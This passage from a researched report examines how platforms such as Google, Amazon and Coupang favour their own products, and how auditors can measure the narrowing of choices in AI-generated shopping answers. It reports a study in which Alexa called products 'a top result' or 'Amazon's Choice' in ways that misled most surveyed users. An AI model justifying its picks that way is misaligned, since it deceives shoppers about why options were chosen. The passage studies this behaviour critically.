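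According to Reuters, the new page highlights one specialised search engine at the top, followed by two others with fewer details. Below them is a row of individual businesses, such as hotels or airlines, without real-time prices. Google's algorithm still decides the order. Someone looking for a hotel in Brussels may therefore see a comparison site first and have to open another page to find out what a room costs.

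Nick Fox, a senior vice-president at Google, said the changes "degrade the user experience for Europeans" and favour intermediaries over local businesses. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it*, reports that an unnamed Google official called them the biggest fall in quality in the search engine's history. Stanciuc points out that outsiders cannot check the warning because every figure behind it comes from Google.

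Businesses that sell directly to travellers share part of Google's concern. Railway, airline and hospitality groups welcomed the finding against Google on the day of the decision, but CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) says the practical details of compliance are unresolved. CER, which represents European railways, and its partners want a remedy that does not favour intermediaries over companies that sell their own tickets and rooms.

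The new layout also gives specialised search engines only three prominent places, so the fourth-ranked one has to rely on the ordinary results, however similar it is to the third. The layout may satisfy a rule about how Google treats its own services, but it doesn't ensure that users see most of the services that could help them.

The Commission has to decide whether the changes are sufficient. In July it described Google's proposals for free shopping, hotel and flight results as "substantial progress towards compliance", but it was still assessing the proposals for shopping advertisements and sports. If Google remains in breach, the Commission could adopt a further decision imposing periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, or up to about €49 million a day based on Alphabet's 2025 turnover.

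Google said in July that it was considering an appeal. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* reports that on 29 September Google announced an appeal against different orders under the same law, which require it to share search data with competitors and open Android to rival AI services. There was no sign by then of an appeal against the search fine. Companies have two months and ten days after receiving such a decision to challenge it, so Google's deadline was probably in early October. An appeal would not have suspended its duty to comply.

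### AI Overviews and AI Mode

The decision does not cover Google's AI-written answers in AI Overviews and AI Mode. In announcing the decision, the Commission said that Google had proposed ways to apply the same principles to both, and that talks would continue. It gave no timeline, according to PPC Land's *EU fines Google 890 million euros and gives it 60 days* (2026). The same article cites reports from May 2026 that the Commission was concerned about Google using its own language model to write the most prominent answer on the page, which might be a new form of self-preferencing.

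The Initiative for Neutral Search, a campaign group, warned that Google could again restrict competition if the rule did not cover AI Overviews and AI Mode. A Frankfurt court has taken a narrower view of what counts as a separate service. In a surgeon's case over an AI Overview, the court acknowledged that it is still unsettled whether such summaries are simply part of a search engine.

Whether a generated page counts as a separate service may depend on what it contains. If AI Mode responds to a request for a kettle with four product cards, prices and a filter, it is comparing offers, which is what made Google's hotel box a separate service. The case would be stronger if the cards used data supplied by a selected group of merchants. Google's argument that results can take any format is most convincing for a short text that summarizes several web pages, which is much closer to an ordinary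 search result.

The Commission would then have to identify similar outside services. If the separate service is the set of kettle cards, an independent price-comparison site is an obvious candidate because it also compares offers. If the separate service is the whole AI assistant, the similar services would be rival assistants. The test applies only to services that Google ranks in its results for "kettle", and rival assistants may not appear there.

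Comparing prominence is the hardest step to apply to AI search. In both decisions, investigators could compare Google's service with rivals because the rivals were still visible somewhere. The comparison sites in the 2017 decision were on page four, and those in the 2026 decision had smaller boxes with fewer features, so investigators could count clicks or list the missing buttons. This can still work for AI Overviews, since the ordinary results remain further down the same page. But an answer in AI Mode may include no comparison sites, which leaves no position or box to compare with Google's.

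To show self-preferencing, an investigator would need evidence that a rival left out of a generated answer would have appeared under equal treatment. The omission alone is not enough, because an answer with four kettles leaves out nearly every website that mentions kettles, including many that have never competed with Google. One way to get this evidence is to enter the same request in ordinary Google Search, record which comparison sites rank highly, and check how many of them appear in the generated answer.

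This method works only while Google keeps an ordinary results page for the same requests. Generated answers can also vary between attempts, so a single missing rival proves little. The Commission examined about 1.7 billion search queries in the Google Shopping case, far more than an outside researcher could usually collect.

Gatekeepers' duty to demonstrate compliance could be especially useful here, because Google can record which sites its system retrieved for an answer and which it then dropped. The Commission could ask for those records instead of trying to reconstruct them from outside.

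Even then, Article 6(5) would cover only some kinds of narrowing, because it applies only when designated gatekeepers favour their own services over similar ones. If an AI-generated page left out the cheapest kettle and showed four that were more expensive, all from independent makers, the shopper would lose a good option, but Google's own services might not benefit.

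## How have outsiders tested marketplaces for favouring their own products?

Amazon sells goods under its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, alongside goods from independent sellers. Journalists and academics who suspect it of favouring its own brands can't inspect its ranking system, so they work from what shoppers see. In most audits, they record where products appear, account for visible signs of quality such as ratings and price, and check whether Amazon's ownership of a brand still predicts a better position.

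### The top spot in search results

*How We Analyzed Amazon's Treatment of Its "Brands" in Search Results* (2021) describes an audit by The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology companies. In January 2021, its reporters ran 11,342 popular searches on Amazon's American site without logging in. They kept the 3,492 searches whose first page included a product from one of Amazon's own brands or from a brand sold only on Amazon.

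Amazon's products filled 5.8% of the places on the search pages but took the top spot in 19.5% of searches. Competing brands took it in 20.8% of searches, although they filled 76.9% of the places. Advertisements took the top spot in the rest, so Amazon's products held almost half of the top spots that did not go to advertisers.

The reporters then trained a statistical model on 1,415 pairs of products that ranked first and second among the unsponsored results. The model used differences in star ratings, number of reviews and clicks, along with whether Amazon sold, shipped or owned the product. It picked the higher-ranked product 73.2% of the time. Removing ownership cut its accuracy to 63.5%, a much larger drop than removing any other feature caused. The reporters left out price because pack sizes varied too much for a fair comparison. This is a serious gap because Amazon's brands tend to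 be cheap.

Amazon replied that it does not favour its own brands in search, and that listings labelled "featured from our brands" were "merchandising placements", not search results. Of the Amazon products in the top spot, 83.9% had this label, so an unlabelled Amazon product came first in only about 3% of searches. The Markup counted the labelled listings because the page's code placed them in the grid of search results. Counting them is reasonable for measuring what shoppers see, but a slot that Amazon reserves for its own brands is not evidence that its ranking algorithm favours them.

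Many shoppers could not have recognized the products as Amazon's, because 37.4% of the products in the sample had neither a label nor a well-known Amazon name. The Markup also commissioned a survey of 1,000 American adults. Only 17% expected the first unsponsored result to be one of Amazon's brands, while about half expected it to be the cheapest, best-rated or best-selling product.

### Searches by real customers

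Anonymous searches miss personalized results. For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) instead asked 184 frequent Amazon customers in the United States to install a browser extension. The extension recorded 228,281 results, including prices and delivery times, from 3,019 searches.

The researchers estimated an equation of this form:

position = α × (Amazon brand) + β × (sponsored) + γ × (other features) + search baseline

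Each of the first two variables equals 1 if its description fits the product and 0 if not. The other features include price, ratings, delivery speed and how closely the product's title matches the search. The baseline makes the equation compare products within the same search. A negative α means Amazon's brands appear nearer the top than similar products.

Amazon's brands ranked 6.2 places higher than other products in the same search, and 3.8 places higher after accounting for other visible features. Those features therefore explained more than a third of the gap. By comparison, sponsored products ranked 6.6 places higher than similar unsponsored ones. Well-known brands such as Duracell and Heinz had no statistically significant advantage, which suggests that brand recognition alone does not explain Amazon's advantage.

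Even a modest advantage of four places can determine whether anyone sees a product. Participants stayed on the first page in 72.1% of searches and saw only about half of the products on a full page.

### Recommendations on product pages

Shoppers also find products through recommendations on other products' pages. Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *When the Umpire is also a Player*, collected these recommendations for 10,775 backpacks and 5,352 batteries on Amazon's Indian site. They compared each page's list of products that other customers had also viewed with its list of sponsored related products. The table gives the average number of product pages that recommended each kind of item.

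| Product | "Also viewed" lists | Sponsored lists |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's batteries | 46 | 520 |
| Other batteries | 11 | 9 |
| Amazon's backpacks | 45 | 164 |
| Other backpacks | 34 | 52 |

The researchers then accounted for ratings, popularity, seller quality and whether Amazon handled delivery. Their estimates imply that an Amazon battery appeared in about 2.6 times as many "also viewed" lists as a comparable rival, and in about 15 times as many sponsored lists. Amazon's backpacks appeared in slightly fewer "also viewed" lists than comparable rivals but in about twice as many sponsored ones. The battery figures are based on only about 16 Amazon products.

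Comparing two lists helps account for hidden quality. A backpack is equally good in both, so quality alone is unlikely to explain why Amazon's advantage appears only in the sponsored list. Advertising could explain it, because sellers pay for sponsored places, but outsiders could not tell whether Amazon's brands paid for theirs. Amazon had told the US Congress that many factors, including the customer's query, determine whether it gives space to advertisers or to its own brands.

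### What outsiders cannot see

Suppose a retailer ranks its own kettle above a rival's with the same price, rating and delivery date. The retailer may know that buyers return the rival's kettle twice as often, but an audit without data on returns would attribute the whole difference in ranking to ownership. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that click and purchase rates, which they could not observe, might justify the higher ranking of Amazon's brands. Leaving out delivery speed can mislead an audit in the same way. The Markup's model included who shipped a product but not how soon it would arrive.

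Audits can also understate favouritism when they treat the number of reviews as a sign of quality. A product that has ranked first for years collects sales and reviews because of its position, so its review count partly reflects favourable placement.

Researchers can rule out hidden differences in product quality by comparing a product with itself. Several sellers may offer the same item on Amazon, which features one of them as the default. Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2023), in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, tested whether items were more visible in search when Amazon was the default seller than when an independent seller was. They found no significant difference in seven of eight samples from the British, French and German sites. In the eighth, of French bestsellers, Amazon had a 4.9% advantage. In a separate comparison, Amazon Basics products were 46% to 50% less visible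 than similar own-brand products from independent sellers.

These results conflict with the others less than they seem to, because Jürgensmeier and Skiera studied only unsponsored results, while Dash and colleagues found the largest gaps in sponsored lists, and most of The Markup's top spots were labelled placements. Together, the three audits suggest that Amazon favoured its brands mainly through promotional slots. Farronato and colleagues found an advantage even after accounting for sponsorship, which fits this explanation less well, but they studied personalized results on the American site. Jürgensmeier and Skiera also adjusted for sales rank, which may have hidden some favouritism.

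Outsiders can also look for sudden changes in ranking, since the product quality they can't observe rarely changes overnight. *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* (Waldfogel, 2024) analysed more than 8 million search results from 22 Amazon sites. It found that, after accounting for basic product features, Amazon's products ranked 24 places better than others on average. Their advantage fell from 30 places to 20 shortly after the EU designated Amazon a gatekeeper in September 2023, while other major brands kept their positions.

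The drop suggests that about ten places of the earlier advantage came from Amazon's ranking decisions rather than better products. It's less clear why Amazon would have changed its approach, because rankings also shifted outside Europe and American authorities sued the company in the same month.

### One spoken answer instead of a page

The closest forerunner of today's shopping assistants is the smart speaker. When a customer asked Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, to buy something, it typically described one product, gave a short reason for choosing it and added it to the cart. The customer could review the cart or order immediately.

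Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *Alexa, in you, I trust!*, compared Alexa's replies with Amazon's website. They put 1,000 shopping requests to an Amazon Echo speaker in India and, as a reference set, ran the same searches on the desktop site at the same time, with the same account and delivery address. Each reply contained only one product, so narrowing was certain. The researchers tested whether that product was the one the website ranked first, and whether the reason given for it meant what customers would take it to mean.

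Alexa chose the website's top unsponsored result in only 32% of cases. For 251 requests, it described its choice as "a top result". Of 100 people surveyed, 62% took this to mean the first result and 33% took it to mean one of the first five. Only 19% of the products Alexa described this way ranked first on the website, and 66 of the 251 did not appear on the first page.

The most common reason, given for 662 requests, was that the product was "Amazon's Choice". Amazon said the label highlights highly rated, well-priced products that are ready to ship. All 662 products had at least four stars. Most respondents understood "well-priced" to mean among the five cheapest on the page, but 77% of the products were not.

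Alexa's pick could differ from the website's top result and still be better, so the researchers asked the same 100 people to choose between the two products for 30 requests where they differed. People chose the website's product 73% of the time. However, they saw only titles, prices and ratings, not delivery dates, so the survey would have missed any benefit from Alexa picking products that arrived sooner.

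The study found that an assistant and a website run by the same company often picked different products as the best, and that the assistant's explanation could hide the difference. Auditors could make the same comparison for newer assistants, such as Alexa for Shopping. The study did not test whether Alexa favoured Amazon's own brands.

### What authorities learned from the inside

Competition authorities can demand internal records, so they do not have to rely only on what the page shows. In June 2024, the Korea Fair Trade Commission announced its decision after investigating Coupang, South Korea's leading online retailer. According to KED Global's *Coupang fined $102 mn for alleged search algorithm manipulation*, the regulator alleged that Coupang had adjusted its rankings to keep at least 64,250 products at the top of search results between February 2019 and July 2023. These products included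 Coupang's own brands and other goods it sold directly.

The regulator also found that Coupang had about 2,000 employees post around 70,000 reviews of its own-brand products, according to Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Readily Pays 162.8 Billion Won in Penalties*. Outside auditors who used reviews to measure quality could have mistaken these products for popular ones and concluded that they deserved their positions.

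The regulator initially set the fine at about 140 billion won, then raised it to 162.8 billion won (about $109 million at June 2026 exchange rates) after adding later sales. Coupang replied that supermarkets also give their own brands prominent places, and that own-brand products made up only 5% of its sales. Its court appeal was still under way in June 2026. Lee (2026), in *Coupang, KFTC clash over ranking algorithms in latest appeal hearing*, reports that the two sides disagreed about whether rankings should reflect a product's objective quality or may reflect the platform's business judgement, so even clear evidence that a company adjusted its rankings may not settle whether it was allowed to.

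In its Amazon case, the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's rules for the Buy Box favoured its own retail business and sellers who used its delivery services. The Buy Box is the part of a product page where customers can add the default seller's offer to their cart. In its 2021 sample, The Markup found that Amazon featured itself in the Buy Box for 40% of the products with several sellers.

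In December 2022, the Commission accepted legally binding commitments from Amazon and closed the case without ruling on whether the company had broken the law. Amazon promised to treat all sellers equally when choosing the featured offer, and to show a second offer when one differed enough in price or delivery. The second offer adds an option to the page instead of only changing the order. The equal-treatment promise lasts five years and the second-offer promise seven, so both should still apply at the end of 2026.

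The US Federal Trade Commission and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023, accusing it of illegally maintaining a monopoly. They allege, among other things, that Amazon biased its search results to favour its own products over ones that it "knows are of better quality". Proving what Amazon knew would require evidence from inside the company.

No court has yet decided whether this allegation is true. In October 2026, Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reported that the two sides were arguing over whether to keep a trial date in late March. At the end of November, *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) gave the date as 29 March 2027, before a judge in Seattle. A separate suit that the FTC and 22 states filed in August 2026 concerns the prices Amazon charges advertisers, not whether it favours its own brands.

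### Do shoppers benefit from Amazon's brands?

Retailers commonly defend own brands as cheap products that customers like. In Farronato and colleagues' 2023 data, Amazon's brands were about 30% cheaper than similar products and had 68% more reviews. Own brands account for almost 20% of products sold in physical shops, but made up only 2.5% of participants' past Amazon orders in the same researchers' later experiment.

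Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025), in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, tested the effect of hiding Amazon's brands from shoppers. They asked 1,579 people to choose everyday products on Amazon, such as batteries and paper towels, and later sent one in three participants an item they had chosen. For one group, a browser extension removed Amazon's brands from search results and moved the remaining products up to fill the gaps. A second group had the same number of products removed at random, and a control group saw the normal pages.

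In categories where Amazon had its own brands, the control group chose them 9.4% of the time. Hiding the brands reduced this share by 7.7 percentage points. About four in five people who would have chosen an Amazon brand therefore picked something else, while the rest could still find one, for example through their past orders. With Amazon's brands hidden, people chose products with similar prices and star ratings to the control group's choices, but about 9,000 fewer reviews on average.

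When the brands were hidden, participants chose different products but did not search more or open more product pages. Over the next eight weeks, with the brands still hidden, they did not visit other retailers' sites relatively more often either. This is some of the most direct evidence of how people respond when options disappear without leaving a visible gap.

The researchers then used these choices to model demand. They estimated that removing Amazon's brands would reduce consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, by 5.4%, or $0.17 per search. About a tenth of the loss would come from other sellers raising their prices, and the rest from shoppers having fewer options. Moving Amazon's brands down to the positions their visible features would justify also left shoppers slightly worse off overall, because some buyers particularly like these brands and benefit from finding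 them quickly.

This is good evidence that favouring own brands need not harm shoppers on average, but it covers a short period. The participants were frequent Amazon customers, and the model does not account for rivals that might leave the market or never launch a product because they rank low. Andrey Fradkin, one of the researchers, joined Amazon in August 2025, after the team had completed the analysis. The demotion estimate also assumes a page that still shows competing products, so it does not apply to a spoken reply that names only one.

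## How can the narrowing of a choice be measured?

When Farronato and colleagues hid Amazon's brands from shoppers, they knew what was missing because they had removed it. An auditor has only the AI-generated page, and must choose a reference set to compare it with before measuring what it leaves out. Which set the auditor chooses can affect the result more than which formula they use. A page with four kettles covers 20% of an ordinary results page with 20 kettles, 2% of a market with 200, and 100% of another user's page that shows the same four.

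### Choosing the reference set

The most natural reference set is the page the user would otherwise have seen, such as the ordinary search results. Dash and colleagues used it when they compared Alexa's picks with Amazon's website. An auditor can also use an older version of the site, but some of the differences will come from changes in stock and prices rather than from the AI system.

Ideally, the operator would randomly assign users to the adapted page or the ordinary one. Expedia ran an experiment of this kind, showing some users hotels in random order and others the order it considered best. A Bank of Canada working paper, *Identifying Consumer-Welfare Changes when Online Search Platforms Change Their List of Search Results* (2020), uses the experiment to measure how the change in order affected users' welfare. Outsiders can't assign users this way, and even a randomized comparison would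 miss a rival's kettle if both pages left it out.

Researchers who test chatbots often send their questions through the company's interface for software developers (its API), which is easier to automate than the public website. To test whether the two give similar results, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put each question to the ChatGPT website and, less than a third of a second after capturing the answer, to the API. On average, the two answers shared 12.0% of their source websites, and 60.9% of the pairs shared none. These figures concern sources, not products, and the two channels may have used different models, but they are a good reason not to treat an API answer as what a consumer would have seen.

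Another method is to compare what two users see on the same interface. This can reveal, for example, that an assistant shows cheap kettles to people on laptops but not to people on phones. But the comparison won't detect a kettle that the assistant leaves out for everyone, because neither list will include it.

Comparing a page with a census of the market would reveal missing options, such as a small manufacturer that never entered the system's candidate pool. But even a fair page will show only a small share of the market, and it is hard to decide what belongs in the census. *Demand Estimation under Uncertain Consideration Sets* reports that the set of options on offer is difficult to define on online platforms because customers usually consider only a small part of the listings.

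Recommendations from other people can substitute for a census and take less work to collect. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) compared AI recommendations with products named in Reddit replies to the same requests. Recommendations from seven models, including GPT-5 and Llama-70B, matched one of the named products between 14.7% and 27.4% of the time, depending on the model and product type. The typical car request had only five replies, and some of the named products may have been criticized rather than recommended. A low match rate is weak evidence of bad advice, since several cars can suit one request.

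Even checking whether a product meets a simple requirement can be difficult. Hallak and colleagues examined 3,129 answers to people who had specified a type of transmission or drivetrain. They could determine whether the recommended car met the requirement in only 390 cases, mostly because the answer did not identify the exact version of the car or reliable data were missing.

The last candidate for the reference set is what the user would pick if they knew about every option. This comes closest to what matters to the user, but nobody can observe it directly. It also reduces the set to a single product, so a page that showed only the shopper's ideal kettle would be perfect by this standard, even though the shopper would have no choice and would see no other manufacturer's products.

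For a retailer's site, the ordinary results page is probably the best starting point, and a census can show whether that page is itself incomplete.

### Calculating the loss

In the kettle example, the reference set R is the 20 kettles on the ordinary results page, and the displayed set D is the 4 kettles on the AI-generated page. O is the set of the retailer's own-brand kettles, and each page shows 2 of them. In the formulas below, n is the number of items in a set, ∩ means the items two sets share, and ∪ means all items in either set.

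The value of an option, v, is its worth to the user minus its price. Assume that all suitable kettles are worth the same to this shopper, and the cheapest costs $30 on the ordinary page and $42 on the AI-generated page.

| Measure | Formula | Kettle example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | n(D ∩ R) / n(R) | 4/20, or 20% |
| Jaccard overlap | n(D ∩ R) / n(D ∪ R) | 4/20, or 20% |
| Operator's share | n(D ∩ O) / n(D), compared with n(R ∩ O) / n(R) | 2/4, or 50%, compared with 2/20, or 10% |
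| User's loss | highest v in R − highest v in D | $12 |

Calculating coverage separately for the retailer's own products and those of other manufacturers makes the pattern clearer. The AI-generated page kept both of the retailer's kettles but only 2 of the 18 (11%) from other manufacturers.

Jaccard overlap equals coverage here because every displayed kettle also appears on the ordinary page. If the AI system replaced one of the four with one that isn't on the ordinary page, coverage would fall to 3/20, or 15%, and Jaccard overlap to 3/21, or about 14%. Jaccard overlap is more useful than coverage for comparing two lists when neither is a natural baseline, such as two users' pages. If each page shows four kettles and they share two, the overlap is 2/6, or about 33%.

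A page with higher coverage can cause a greater loss. If the four displayed kettles included the $30 one, coverage would still be 20%, but the shopper would lose nothing. If a page omitted only the $30 kettle, coverage would be 95%, but the shopper would have to pay more. If an AI system found a suitable kettle elsewhere for $25, the loss would be negative, meaning the shopper would gain.

The formula for loss assumes that shoppers pick the best option they see. But in the alignment paradox described earlier, the best kettle was on the shortlist and the shopper bought another. An auditor can account for this by replacing the highest value in D with the value of what the shopper buys.

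### Why a random draw is the wrong final test

The page shows only four of the 20 kettles, and both of the retailer's own-brand kettles are among them. There are 4,845 ways to choose 4 kettles from 20. Of these, 153 include both own-brand kettles, since the other two must come from the remaining 18. A random draw would therefore include both with a probability of 153/4,845, or about 3.2%.

Suppose a shopping assistant shows four of a store's 20 kettles, including both of the store's own-brand models. A random draw of four would include both about 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation for one such page, although an auditor who checked 100 pages would expect to find about three by chance. More importantly, shoppers don't want an assistant that picks at random. If the shopper asked for a quiet kettle under $50, and only six of the 20 qualified, including both own-brand models, a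 random draw of four from those six would include both with a probability of 6/15, or 40%. If the own-brand kettles were the quietest and cheapest, any sensible assistant would include them.

A better test is to rank the 20 kettles by the criteria the shopper stated and compare the top four with the AI-generated page. If price is the only criterion, the $30 kettle should be on the page, and its absence needs an explanation. However, people rarely say how much each criterion matters. Hallak and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a "large and cheap" car. One adviser may suggest a roomier car and another a cheaper one, without either being wrong.

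Asking another AI model to settle such questions is risky because the order of the options can change its answer. Hallak and colleagues had six models compare their own car recommendations with one from the Reddit replies, and showed each pair in both orders. In 94 of 367 comparisons, the smallest model, Llama-8B, chose the first car listed in both orders.

An AI system can also change the criteria before it compares any products. If a parent says that either an SUV or a minivan would do and the model treats this as a request for an SUV, it excludes every minivan. Hallak and colleagues suggest testing the stages separately. An auditor can ask the model to list candidates and see whether a product appears, then supply a list that includes the product and see whether the model chooses it. A product that fails only the first test was excluded before the final choice. However, asking a model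 to write out its steps may change its recommendation, and the model may consider options that it never lists.

An auditor can isolate the effect of ownership by moving the retailer's brand name from one kettle to another in the model's input, while keeping each kettle's price, rating and description the same. If a kettle appears on the page only when it carries the retailer's name, the name is affecting the selection.

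In *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, Haupt (2026) provides a theoretical basis for this kind of test, arguing that the relevant question is how the platform would treat the same item if only its ownership changed.

However, ownership can affect how good an offer is, for example if the retailer delivers its own products more reliably. Haupt's definition therefore allows ownership to influence the ranking, but only through an accurate prediction of how likely the user is to choose the offer. This is written A ⊥ R | Y′, C, where A is ownership, R is the offer's position, Y′ is the prediction and C describes the competing offers. It means that once the prediction and the competing offers are known, ownership provides no further information about the offer's position. Haupt applies the same rule to AI agents, which can favour an affiliated company when they decide which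 merchants to consider, which pages to open or what to put in the cart.

A change after a label swap is strong evidence that the brand name matters, but the auditor still has to check whether the name gave the model useful information about the product. The model may also identify a famous kettle from its description despite the false label. Swapping labels requires control over the product data, which is one reason researchers build mock shops.

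Auditors with sales data can use an outcome test instead. If a retailer gives its own kettles better positions than they deserve, those kettles should sell less well than rivals' kettles in the same positions. In *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2023) define a ranking as biased if a different one could produce a higher weighted total of benefits to buyers and sellers. They compared the outcome test with the more common method, which adjusts for visible product features, using simulations and data from Amazon, Expedia and Spotify. The outcome test is less vulnerable to hidden differences in quality, but it needs data that outsiders seldom have unless the law gives them access.

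### Control accounts

In *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014), Hannak, Soeller and colleagues developed a way to separate personalization from random variation. They tested ten large American retailers and six travel sites for price steering, in which a site changes which products it shows, or their order, so that some users see more expensive ones first.

Two people who run the same search may see different results because an item sold out between the searches or because different data centres handled them. Hannak and colleagues therefore ran one version of each test twice. To compare Firefox with Safari, for example, they would send two identical searches from Firefox and one from Safari at the same time. Any difference between the two Firefox pages is noise. If those pages share 90% of their products on average but only 60% with the Safari page,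 the extra difference is probably due to the browser. The method estimates how often personalization occurs over many searches, but it can't show whether personalization caused any single difference.

The researchers first applied this method to 300 real users. The users' searches passed through a server that sent two control searches for each one. The researchers found price steering or different prices for the same item at four retailers and five travel sites. They could not tell what had triggered the differences, because real users differ in many ways at once.

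To find the triggers, the researchers created fake accounts that differed in one feature, such as the browser, the operating system or whether the user was logged in. They used some accounts for a week to click on or book either the cheapest or the most expensive results. They compared the results using three measures.

Jaccard overlap showed whether two users saw the same products, which is the measure most relevant to narrowing. Kendall's τ showed whether the products were in the same order, from 1 for identical order to −1 for the reverse. The third measure, normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), showed how close the expensive products were to the top. It starts with a score for the page:

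DCG = p₁ + p₂/log₂2 + p₃/log₂3 + …

Here p₁ is the price of the first product, p₂ the price of the second, and so on. The nDCG is this score divided by the score for the same products listed from most to least expensive. For example, three kettles listed at $60, $40 and $30 score about 118.9. The reverse order scores about 107.9, so its nDCG is 0.91, compared with 1 for the expensive-first order.

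Home Depot's site showed phone and desktop users almost entirely different products on most days, and the ones shown to phone users were more expensive. Someone comparing only the order of the results could have missed how many products had been replaced.

The controls were most useful on Expedia, where two identical accounts never received matching results. Each account's results did consistently match those of some other accounts with which it had nothing obvious in common. Hannak and colleagues suspected that Expedia was using cookies, the small files that let a site recognize a browser, to assign users to hidden test groups. When they cleared one account's cookies after every search, its results switched between those of three groups. More than 60% of the results shown to one group differed from those shown to the others, and two of the groups saw more expensive hotels near the top. Expedia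 confirmed that it ran extensive tests of this kind.

Without the duplicate accounts, the researchers might have blamed these differences on the browser or operating system. An AI assistant that tests several versions of its page could mislead auditors in the same way. The method also can't prove that a site treats everyone alike, as Hannak and colleagues acknowledge, because the site may respond to a feature nobody tested.

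### Data from real users

Fake accounts have thin histories, so one that clicks on expensive hotels for a week crudely imitates someone who has used a site for ten years. Data donated by real users show what long-term users actually see.

Mikians, Gyarmati and colleagues (2013), in *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce*, collected prices through a browser extension as 340 people shopped for things they wanted. They used these data to find the shops where prices varied most, then searched those shops systematically from different locations and with different browser settings. An audit of AI assistants could likewise use donated conversations to find suspicious omissions and controlled tests to look for the cause.

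Jürgensmeier and Skiera suggest that participants could also request the personal data a platform holds about them. This would help researchers tell whether glass kettles were missing from a shopper's list because the shopper had returned one. However, volunteers may not be typical users, and they search for different things at different times, so their lists are hard to compare directly.

### How many times to ask an AI system

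A paired-query test sends two requests that differ in one respect and compares the responses. Chatbots complicate these tests because they can name different products each time they receive the same request. In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked Google's AI Overviews, Gemini and ChatGPT 117 product questions three times each. The average Jaccard overlap between repeated answers was 0.421 for AI Overviews, 0.287 for Gemini and 0.178 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's answers differed from one another about as much as they differed from AI Overviews' answers. The true overlaps are somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products.

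An auditor should therefore repeat the question and record how often a kettle appears. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) reports 30 runs of each prompt. Even with 30 runs, the 95% confidence interval for a product that appears in half of the answers extends about 17 percentage points either way. That many runs would not reliably distinguish an own-brand kettle that appears 60% of the time from a rival that appears 40% of the time.

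The study also measured overlap between repeated runs of one prompt separately from overlap between different wordings. Like Hannak and colleagues' duplicate accounts, the repeated runs can help an auditor avoid attributing ordinary randomness to a change of wording. Prompts that added a constraint, such as a location, had an average overlap of only 0.135.

Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, proposes running a small pilot to decide how many repetitions an audit needs. The calculation compares two kinds of variation. Let B be the variance between the average results for different prompts, which the audit is trying to detect, and W the variance between repeated answers to the same prompt. With n runs of each prompt, the reliability of the averages is

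G = B / (B + W/n)

G is close to 1 when the differences between prompts are much larger than the remaining noise. Setting G to 0.8 and solving for n, the number of runs per prompt, gives n = 4W/B. If the variance among repeated answers to the same prompt (W) is three times the variance between prompts (B), the audit needs 12 runs of each prompt.

The number of runs needed can vary widely. Across 250 questions about brands, one or two runs were enough to reach a reliability of 0.8, because some questions produced many more brand names than others. For five versions of a single question about gifts, five runs gave a reliability of only 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.52. A paired-query test also compares versions of one question, so it is likely to need many runs. In Żatuchin's simulations, five runs detected a large difference only 15% to 19% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the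 time took 15 to 25 runs.

These numbers need some caution because Żatuchin is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, a company whose product uses the method, and all five reanalysed studies came from the same research group. An earlier version of the paper also recommended fixed numbers of runs, but the corrected version withdraws them because the results behind them turned out to come from synthetic data. The formula is standard statistics and does not depend on those data.

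Repeating a prompt averages out only random variation. If a model always omits the same kettle, an auditor who runs the prompt a hundred times will measure the omission more precisely but won't learn why it happens. Companies also update their systems without notice, so an auditor should alternate the two versions of a prompt instead of running one on Monday and the other on Friday.

### Do four similar kettles count as four options?

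Coverage depends only on the number of options, so a page with four nearly identical steel kettles scores the same as a page with one steel, one glass, one plastic and one travel kettle. Economists have long debated whether counting options is a sensible way to measure freedom of choice.

*On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) starts from three assumptions. Any two sets with only one option each offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which set offers more freedom.

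Together, these assumptions imply that freedom of choice must be measured by counting options. A steel kettle alone offers as much freedom as a glass kettle alone. If we add a plastic kettle to both, the two pairs must still offer equal freedom. Repeating this step shows that all sets of the same size offer equal freedom, and the second assumption implies that larger sets offer more.

Pattanaik and Xu took this result as a sign that something was wrong with the assumptions, as van Hees (2004) explains in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*. In their example, the assumptions imply that a traveller who can choose between a train and a red car has only as much freedom as one who can choose between a blue car and a red car. Most people would say the first traveller has more. Pattanaik and Xu suggested dropping the third assumption, because a new option adds little to a set that already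 contains something similar.

The economist Amartya Sen replied that the real fault was ignoring what people want. On this view, losing the option of a kettle they would never buy hardly reduces a shopper's freedom. Van Hees thinks preferences affect how valuable someone's freedom is, but not how much of it they have.

Other economists tried to measure diversity directly. Some proposals measure the distance between the most different options. Van Hees objects that, by this measure, a law allowing only the two most extreme political opinions would offer as much freedom of speech as one that also allowed everything in between. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed grouping similar options and counting the groups. This solves the problem of the two cars, but it treats all differences between groups as equally large.

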